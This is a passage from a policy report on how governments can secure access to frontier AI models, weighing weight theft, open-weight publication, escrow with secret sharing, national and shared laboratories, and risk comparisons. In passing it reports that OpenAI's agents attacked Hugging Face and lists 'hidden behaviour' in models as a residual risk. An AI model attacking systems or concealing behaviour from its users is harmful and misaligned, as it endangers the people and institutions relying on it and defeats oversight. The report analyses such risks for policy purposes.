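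For now, national programmes are rarely the developers most optimistic about publishing models, because Chinese companies publish much stronger ones. The United States was considering restrictions on open-weight models in the summer of 2026, but an American rule would not bind Chinese companies. If those companies stop publishing, as Alibaba has begun to do, a state programme's decision to publish could determine whether dangerous capabilities spread.

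### Would rivals build their own?

One government's model may also prompt its neighbour to build one. Nuclear weapons spread partly in this way. When India carried out nuclear tests in May 1998, Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks. But nuclear weapons spread to far fewer countries than people feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today.

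American promises to defend allies may be part of the reason. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) concluded that such guarantees significantly reduced allies' inclination to seek their own nuclear weapons. They were responding to scholars who doubted that the promises worked, and they combined a statistical comparison of many countries with a close look at South Korea's decisions between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) similarly argue that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee decide they need the bomb.

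The South Korean case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a promise of protection. President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops. Washington then pressed Seoul and Paris to cancel the sale of a French plant that could have produced plutonium, and the sale collapsed in 1976. The United States was both protecting South Korea and willing to threaten it. It also tends to protect states that face serious threats or have agreed not to build nuclear weapons, which makes the effect of its guarantees harder to isolate.

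By analogy, if Washington promised its allies dependable access to frontier models, fewer of them might build their own. The promise would probably work best on states that mainly worry about being cut off. It would do less to dissuade India, which wants models in its own languages, or France, which objects to the concentration of technological power. Guaranteed access would make allies' supply more reliable, but the supplier would still control the models.

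Allies would also have to believe the promise of remote access. American soldiers in South Korea make the promise to defend it credible, because an attack on the country would kill Americans too. Nothing similar backs a promise of remote access, which an official can withdraw in an afternoon, as Lutnick did in June 2026. A supplier could make the promise much more credible by placing a copy of the weights in the allied country, but each copy adds a place from which the weights could be stolen.

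Allies' promises may not stop states from building their own AI models. Western Europe had a defence guarantee and free use of GPS, but it still built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Building Galileo broke no rule and brought no sanctions, and the same is true of training a model. States that sought nuclear weapons faced a treaty, inspections and the loss of American support. If these penalties did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, promises alone will do less to stop the spread of AI development.

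There is little sign yet that governments are building models because a neighbour has one. They mostly cite the dominance of American and Chinese companies as their reason. That could change if a national model gave its owner a clear military advantage, for example in finding flaws in an opponent's networks.

Ward-Jackson and McBride borrow a different idea from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has a large civilian nuclear industry, a stock of separated plutonium and the skills to build a bomb fairly quickly. They recommend that Europe keep a similar "AI latency", meaning the staff, data and computing power to build an adequate model in a crisis. This creates no frontier weights to steal in normal times, but it spreads know-how. In a crisis, several countries might start building at once, when they would have the least time for security.

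### When a stolen or published model adds little

A stolen model, like one with weak safeguards, is dangerous mainly for what it can do that public models can't. Anthropic made the same point about the June order after weaker models, one of them Chinese, reproduced the findings behind it. Anthropic calls this difference "capability gain" in its draft scale for jailbreaks. The capability gain from a leak of South Korea's current national models would be close to zero, because anyone can download better ones.

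This reply fails once a national model overtakes the best public model at any one dangerous skill. Open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, so a national model a year behind the frontier is still well behind them, while one three months behind has probably passed them. A national model can also trail public models overall but lead in one skill, for instance if a defence ministry trains it on secret collections of software flaws, so a general benchmark isn't enough to show whether the reply holds.

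The gain from stealing a model also shrinks with time. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reported fears in April 2026 that open-weight models could match Mythos within six months. If they do, a thief gets a head start of only a few months, but defenders need those months to repair their systems.

Limiting the number of developers would not stop capabilities from spreading by distillation either. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying its models. Anthropic now has a smaller model paraphrase some of what Fable 5 writes between steps of a task, which makes the text less useful for training. The company described these defences as "not yet highly robust". It has a commercial interest in blaming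 copycats for Chinese progress, but a rival can learn from a model without access to its weights.

Wider access helps defenders too. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that a Chinese open-weight model helped contain the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), some security experts argue that releasing Mythos to everyone would have made the world safer, because every defender could have used it to find and repair flaws.

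That argument depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in hours, but hospitals and power stations may take months to install the repair. Biological defenses take much longer, since a new vaccine needs testing and manufacture before it protects anyone. The argument therefore fails for a model that would substantially help someone make a pandemic pathogen, even if it also helps laboratories. Anthropic is watching for a related threshold, at which a model could help a moderately funded team with expert support cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19.

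### The danger of too few holders

Limiting frontier models to a few developers also has a drawback, because those developers can decide what everyone else may have. Discussing Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to chosen partners, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". That decision may well have been right, but governments and hospitals elsewhere had no say in it.

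With today's models, the main risks of depending on a few developers are high prices, pressure from the supplier state and losing access. The risks would be much greater if AI could do the work of whole teams of leading scientists in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic thinks this is plausible as early as 2027 and could rapidly upset the global balance of power. A country without such a model might then be unable to catch up, and no court or parliament outside the supplier state could restrain the company or government that had one.

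The best argument for more frontier developers is that they can act as counterweights, but it applies at the same level of capability at which a theft or careless release would do the most harm. Once a single leaked copy would let a small group kill very large numbers of people, a new developer is a safe counterweight only if it can stop the most capable states from stealing its model weights, which no developer can yet do.

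Below that point, the number of new holders matters. As with bargaining power, the first alternative to the American developers would bring allies most of the benefit, but the risk of theft grows with each new holder. On the earlier assumptions, going from three holders to four raises the yearly chance of a theft from 6 to 8 per cent, while going to 15 raises it to 26 per cent. A single allied project would therefore be a much better choice than a dozen national ones, provided the partners don't each keep a copy of the weights.

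## Arrangements between building and buying

A government that can't afford a frontier model but doesn't want to depend on one foreign company has other choices. Chatham House concludes that most countries can't reach complete technological independence but can gain some control and leverage. Seven arrangements offer some of both, and a government can combine several.

### Contracts with several foreign suppliers

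The cheapest step is to sign up a second or third foreign supplier. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks ordinary subscriptions and API contracts are too weak to secure supply, because AI developers are young companies that keep changing their prices and products. He recommends that governments negotiate a framework agreement with each developer, covering the government's own purchases and setting guarantees that local firms could rely on in their contracts. OpenAI already has agreements with countries, but Leicht finds most such deals too narrow to supply an entire economy.

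A good agreement would require the developer to give notice before it retires a model, help move stored data to a competitor, and reserve computing capacity for the state. Reserved capacity is the expensive part, because somebody has to pay for chips that mostly sit idle. The developer could lower the price by selling that capacity to customers who agree to give it up at short notice, as electricity companies do with some factories.

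ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has already benefited from dealing with two suppliers. Anthropic agreed in principle in June 2026 to give it Mythos 5, but the agency received the model three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic or Washington caused the delay. The European Commission could use an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it waited. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reached ENISA within about a week. Techzine adds that the agency still did not have Mythos 5.1, the latest version.

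No contract protects a customer from the supplier's government. Commercial contracts usually excuse a company that stops work because the law requires it, so a ministry might not get compensation. Leicht also suggests spreading the work over data centres in several places, such as Norway and the Gulf. That helps in a chip shortage, but a US government order binds an American company wherever its data centres are.

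A supplier under a different government would help more. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU's AI partnerships with twelve countries and finds that others seek Europe out as a partner. It also warns that such partnerships can create new dependencies.

### A promise of access

A dependent state can also ask the supplier state to promise not to cut off access. Allies tried this days after the June order. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) report in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that delegates raised the idea with Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, around the G7 summit's opening dinner. One diplomat said the trusted partners could be countries or companies. Stargardter reports in *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos* that the French president,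 Emmanuel Macron, expected progress within weeks.

Some allies later got access, but none appears to have gained a right to it, and the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration continued with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had said would bring Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. An EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a future dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity.

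Washington meanwhile made "trusted partner" a status for companies. A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the White House had begun deciding who gets the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that it approves companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for a status that gives them access to models before public release, without clear information about how the status works.

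According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration finished the "voluntary framework" behind the scheme in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally can't rely much on a developer's promise if neither of them knows whether the developer is allowed to keep it.

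The closest thing to a general American promise of access is Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to models. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, quotes its aim of giving "access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements". This aim has no set quantity, date or penalty. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the initiative divides countries into allies, who help build the technology, and clients, who can buy it on transactional terms.

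Such a promise costs little money but may restrict what else a state can do. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling countries that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined as well as signing Pax Silica, but the wording could also cover an allied laboratory. Reuters, which obtained the draft, couldn't establish whether Washington ever sent it. In November the United States sought to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact, to be signed in San Francisco on the 15th. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to risks to their freedom to regulate.

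A country's status can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in a group of countries that needed licences for advanced chips, and by May the Trump administration had scrapped the scheme.

A treaty would be more useful if it specified which models it covers, how soon after their American release allies get them, what reasons justify a withdrawal, and how much notice the supplier state must give. Notice might matter most, because a duty to consult allies before the June letter would at least have made someone consider its effect on them. Brookings suggests a milder version, in which Washington reviews the safety of leading models with trusted G7 partners instead of surprising them with embargoes. An American president who wanted to act quickly could ignore either arrangement, and no court could restore allies' access to Anthropic's models while the dispute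 continued.

### Weights in escrow

A provider can break a promise of access more easily than it can take back a copy of the weights. Software buyers have long protected themselves through escrow, in which the supplier leaves its source code with a neutral agent who hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could deposit an encrypted copy of a model in the dependent state, under an agreement listing the events that would trigger release of the key.

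Neither side should hold the whole key, since one could then refuse to release it and the other could open the copy at will. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 solves this. Treat the key as a number *K*, choose two random numbers *a* and *b*, and draw the curve:

$$f(x) = K + a x + b x^2$$

Each of five holders gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. Any two points are consistent with every possible key, so two holders together learn nothing about it. (Real systems use remainder arithmetic, which closes some loopholes.) Suppose the holders are the developer, the supplier state, the dependent state and two neutral bodies. The dependent state could release the weights over American objections only if both neutral bodies agreed.

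The release conditions are much harder to write. One obvious condition is that access has stopped for, say, seven days. Under that rule, allies would have received Mythos 5 on 19 June 2026, while American officials were insisting that the model was too dangerous to export. A supplier would not sign an agreement that turned a safety recall into a worldwide release. The neutral bodies would therefore have to judge whether a cut-off was a real recall, but in June the American government had published no technical evidence they could use.

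American law is another obstacle. Depositing weights abroad is an export, though answering a question remotely may not be. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have regulated the storage of advanced weights in every country, with almost no restrictions for a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Without such a rule, Washington could forbid new deposits or threaten to punish an agent who released weights already deposited, so the agreement would need American consent in advance.

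Washington has a reason to refuse such an arrangement, because if a cut-off automatically gave the dependent state a copy of the model, threatening one would provide almost no leverage. The best argument for agreeing is commercial, since the administration wants allies to build on American AI and this arrangement would give them a good reason to.

Storing a copy of the model, a few terabytes, costs almost nothing, but the dependent state would also have to pay for chips to run it, engineers who know how to run it, and rehearsals. The developer would have to deposit each new version along with its software and filters. Each copy would match the best available models for a few months after its release, then fall behind.

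Each deposit also gives thieves another target. On the earlier assumption that each holder has a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing the weights, three developers face a combined risk of 6 per cent. Ten allied deposits with the same risk would raise it to 23 per cent. An encrypted copy that nobody uses should be much safer than one in daily use, and if each deposit's risk were 0.5 per cent, the total would be about 10 per cent. The risk would jump on release, when several states might start running the model at once.

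### A downloaded model kept ready

A government can get much of the benefit of escrow without anyone's consent by downloading an open-weight model. The harder part is preparing to use it. A ministry needs to load the model on chips it controls, adapt its prompts, complete security approval and get staff used to the model's answers. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend that governments routinely switch between model providers and commit to buying some open-source systems, so that they are used to switching if they have to do it in a crisis. To practise, a ministry could run a few offices on the downloaded model for one day a month.

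The main expense is chips. At Epoch AI's estimated costs, $100 million a year would cover more than 1,000 of the newest ones. On ordinary days, researchers could use them for experiments or to train small models, as long as the ministry could reclaim them within hours.

This arrangement depends on companies continuing to publish their models, and Leicht doubts that they will. It is hard for a developer to meet its revenue targets while giving away its most impressive work, and worries about misuse grow as models become more capable. China might keep publishing strong models to undercut American rivals, but it could stop once other countries relied on them. Alibaba and Meta have already kept some recent models closed.

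Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the US administration's August framework exempts American companies' open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme would not bind Chinese laboratories either, so the White House still has to decide what to do about their models. If it pressed allies to avoid them, countries without a good American or European alternative would lose their best fallback.

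If developers stopped publishing open-weight models, the harm to states that rely on them would build slowly. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about four months, or 8 points. If the frontier keeps advancing at that rate of 2 points a month, a copy downloaded just before publishing stopped would be 32 points behind a year later, about four times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A state would therefore have perhaps a year to respond, and much less in security work.

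### A modest national model that is always on

A national sub-frontier model protects a state if other developers stop publishing model weights, provided its developer trains it from scratch. Like any fallback, it is more dependable if it handles some real work every day, but staff then have to correct its errors. If a benefits office with a million cases a year sends a tenth of them to a national model that handles 90 per cent acceptably, staff will have to correct 10,000 cases a year.

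Regular use is also in tension with Leicht's warning against forcing ministries to use a national champion, since an office that must send it a tenth of its cases is already under some compulsion. A government can limit the harm by choosing tasks where the model does well, publishing its error rates and capping the share of cases it handles. But the government may raise the cap whenever the developer needs customers.

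Leicht suggests that European allies share Mistral as this fallback, which would spread the cost. But he isn't sure that following the frontier will stay affordable, because the cost of following rises with the cost of leading, while most of the revenue may go to the leaders.

Mistral is also only partly independent. Brookings reports that the company is expanding into European data centres and hosting other companies' models, and that it relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft's money and customers. Mistral would still be running immediately after an American cut-off, since its models and machines are already in Europe. Whether it could train the next model would depend on how extensive the American restrictions were.

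### The ability to build one quickly

Ward-Jackson and McBride's "AI latency", modelled on Japan's ability to make a nuclear weapon quickly, means waiting for a crisis to build a model. It has five parts:

1. A permanent laboratory that distils and adapts leading open-weight models, as Singapore's programme does.
2. Shared computing power and high-quality datasets on home soil.
3. Staff who know the whole process, from preparing data to testing and safety.
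4. Governments that buy open-source AI and practise switching models.
5. An agreed trigger that starts the full effort, which they liken to NATO's mutual defence clause.

They expect a coalition of willing countries to do this, because waiting for all of Europe would take too long. Each member would need a skilled national institution, which might be Mistral in France, the Sovereign Tech Agency in Germany and the AI Security Institute in Britain. They cite an estimate that a fully European technology stack would cost $300 billion and take a decade, and consider that out of reach. They don't estimate the cost of latency, but it would be far lower. A core team of 300 engineers at $200,000 each would cost $60 million a year, and Europe already has public supercomputers.

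Those machines could do the training quickly. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, could supply that in about five days. If experiments and mistakes raised the total tenfold, it would take seven weeks. Sarvam, which had trained models before, needed six months on fewer chips. A reasonable guess is therefore several months for a team that has its data ready, and much longer for one that doesn't.

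Sudden export restrictions are one of the proposed triggers for an emergency training run. Taken literally, that trigger would have started a run during the 19-day cut-off of June 2026, and the run would still have been in its early stages when access came back. A sensible trigger would depend on how long officials expect a cut-off to last, which they would have to guess. Ministries would need something else to use in the meantime, so latency only makes sense alongside a downloaded model that is ready now.

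The nuclear analogy is also weaker than it looks. A bomb built to an old design still works, and a rival who knows that Japan could make one takes that into account. An AI model is worth having only if it compares well with what others have, so a state must keep practising current methods to stay able to build one. A latent programme that practises enough to stay useful has to train models every year, which makes it a modest national programme with a smaller budget.

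### A laboratory shared by several states

The most ambitious arrangement is a joint developer that aims for the frontier. The economic case is that several countries can share the work of training a model, and each can then run it as much as it needs. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. The essay adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though many of them presumably work for American companies.

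Advocates usually point to three precedents. They differ more than the advocates tend to admit:

| | Who pays | Who governs | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Member states, in proportion to national income | A council in which each member has one vote | Everyone, because CERN publishes its results |
| Airbus | Governments lent money for development, and the companies repaid it from sales | At first partner companies with fixed shares of the work; since 2001 a single company with governments as minority shareholders | Any airline that pays |
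| Intelsat, a satellite operator (1964 to 2001) | National telecoms operators, in proportion to their use | A board with votes in proportion to investment | Any country, member or not, for a charge |

A CERN for AI would publish its models, which would spread any dangerous capabilities they had. CERN's founding treaty also bars it from military work, but cyber defence is one of the main reasons governments want a frontier model. The CERN pattern therefore suits safety research or a model well behind the frontier.

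The economist Diane Coyle argues in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (Social Europe, 2025) that Europe should build that infrastructure the way it built Airbus. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Britain and Spain joined later. Governments supported it with research money, training and promises to buy its aircraft, and kept each country interested by giving it a speciality in the supply chain. For AI, Coyle would add access to public computers and to government data that American firms can't use.

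Countries can divide the work of building an aircraft more easily than the work of building a model. Britain can make an aircraft's wings while Germany makes the fuselage, but a large training run normally needs thousands of closely connected chips. Data preparation and testing are easier to share out. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train one model across separate centres, each of which keeps control of its own data. If these methods work at full scale, they would make training easier to share too.

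Intelsat was the only one of these projects that included a superpower. Comsat, an American company, managed it and held 61 per cent of the investment at the start, but the American share shrank as other countries used the system more. In an AI version, allies would invest in an American developer in return for votes and access. The United States also protected Intelsat from competition. It agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, only if the two countries didn't use it commercially, which strengthened the European case for building the Ariane rocket.

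Leicht's *The Moonshot* gives the most detailed plan for doing without the United States, though he says readers may take it as a demonstration of why such a plan would never work. The founding members of the joint laboratory would probably be the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. The laboratory would work like a private company, with leaders chosen for their research record, and each government would appoint a minister-level "czar" to deal with it and keep other officials away. Outsiders could pay for guaranteed access but would get no vote.

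He guesses it would cost $500 billion over four years, including about $275 billion to $300 billion for some 3 million advanced chips and their data centres, and $25 billion to buy up roughly half of the members' existing AI companies. For the EU, Canada and Australia together, $125 billion a year is about half a per cent of economic output, or $240 per person. That may still be too little, because Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power exceed the whole budget, although much of that power will serve customers.

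The OECD essay makes a joint effort look far cheaper than Leicht does because it counts only training runs, which it puts at hundreds of millions of dollars today and several billion within a few years. But final runs are a small part of what a laboratory spends on research, so Leicht's figure is closer to the cost of competing at the frontier. Brookings estimates that a narrower programme in robotics and industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars, and that existing European and national funds could supply tens of billions.

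Poor governance delayed Galileo for years, through quarrels over national shares of the work and a failed private concession, and AI would keep advancing during a similar delay. Leicht proposes independent management to prevent this, but he also expects sites in several cities and data centres in some countries for political reasons, and the quarrels over Galileo began with decisions of this kind. To deal with members who lose interest, he would have them commit most of their money at the start and lose their stake in the company if they leave.

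A shared laboratory also brings back, on a smaller scale, the problem of depending on another country. If the model runs in one place, the host country could cut off its partners. Giving every member a copy prevents this, but each copy adds a place from which the model could be stolen. The partners could limit copies to three or four secure sites in different countries and guarantee the other members access from at least two of them.

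No such laboratory exists yet, and the projects under way, such as Japan's Noetra and South Korea's planned frontier programme, are smaller and mostly national. The EU is concentrating on computing power. In February 2025 it announced a goal of €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money that should attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The OECD essay forecast that five gigafactories would deliver more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, a date that looks very optimistic because the tender has only just opened.

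Europe could borrow jointly for a larger project, but every member state must agree to changes in the EU's long-term budget, and repayments on its pandemic borrowing begin in 2028. Many governments therefore seem to be hedging. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that these governments will join Pax Silica, work with American companies where they can, and "build around what we can't".

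### How the arrangements compare

The table assumes that a state mainly uses an American model by remote access and adds one arrangement to it. It also assumes that any model the state runs itself is on domestic chips. "Shared failure" means a common-cause failure. The last column shows what each arrangement adds to the spread of dangerous capabilities.

| Arrangement | Technical outage | Shared failure | Legal cut-off | Interference with behaviour | Spread of dangerous capabilities |
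|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several foreign suppliers | Good protection | Partial; suppliers may share networks, chips and training data | Little, unless they answer to different governments | Can switch, but can't inspect or retrain | Nothing |
| Promised access | None | None | Lasts as long as the supplier state keeps its word | None, unless the treaty covers it | Very little |
| Weights in escrow | None until release | None until release | Strong for months after release, then fades | Fixes the version after release; hidden behaviour remains | More places to steal from |
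| Downloaded model kept ready | Good protection | Good, except for flaws both models have | Strong; fades if publishing stops | Can retrain it, but hidden behaviour may remain | Nothing, as the weights are already public |
| Modest national model, always on | Good protection | Best, if trained from scratch | Strong, but limited by its quality | Strongest, apart from tampered training data | Little while better models are public |
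| Latent capacity | None | None | Helps only if the cut-off lasts many months | None until the state builds a model | Spreads know-how |
| Shared frontier laboratory | Good protection | Good, if trained from scratch | Strong against Washington until chips run short; partners could still cut access | Decided jointly with partners | Highest, and rises with each copy |
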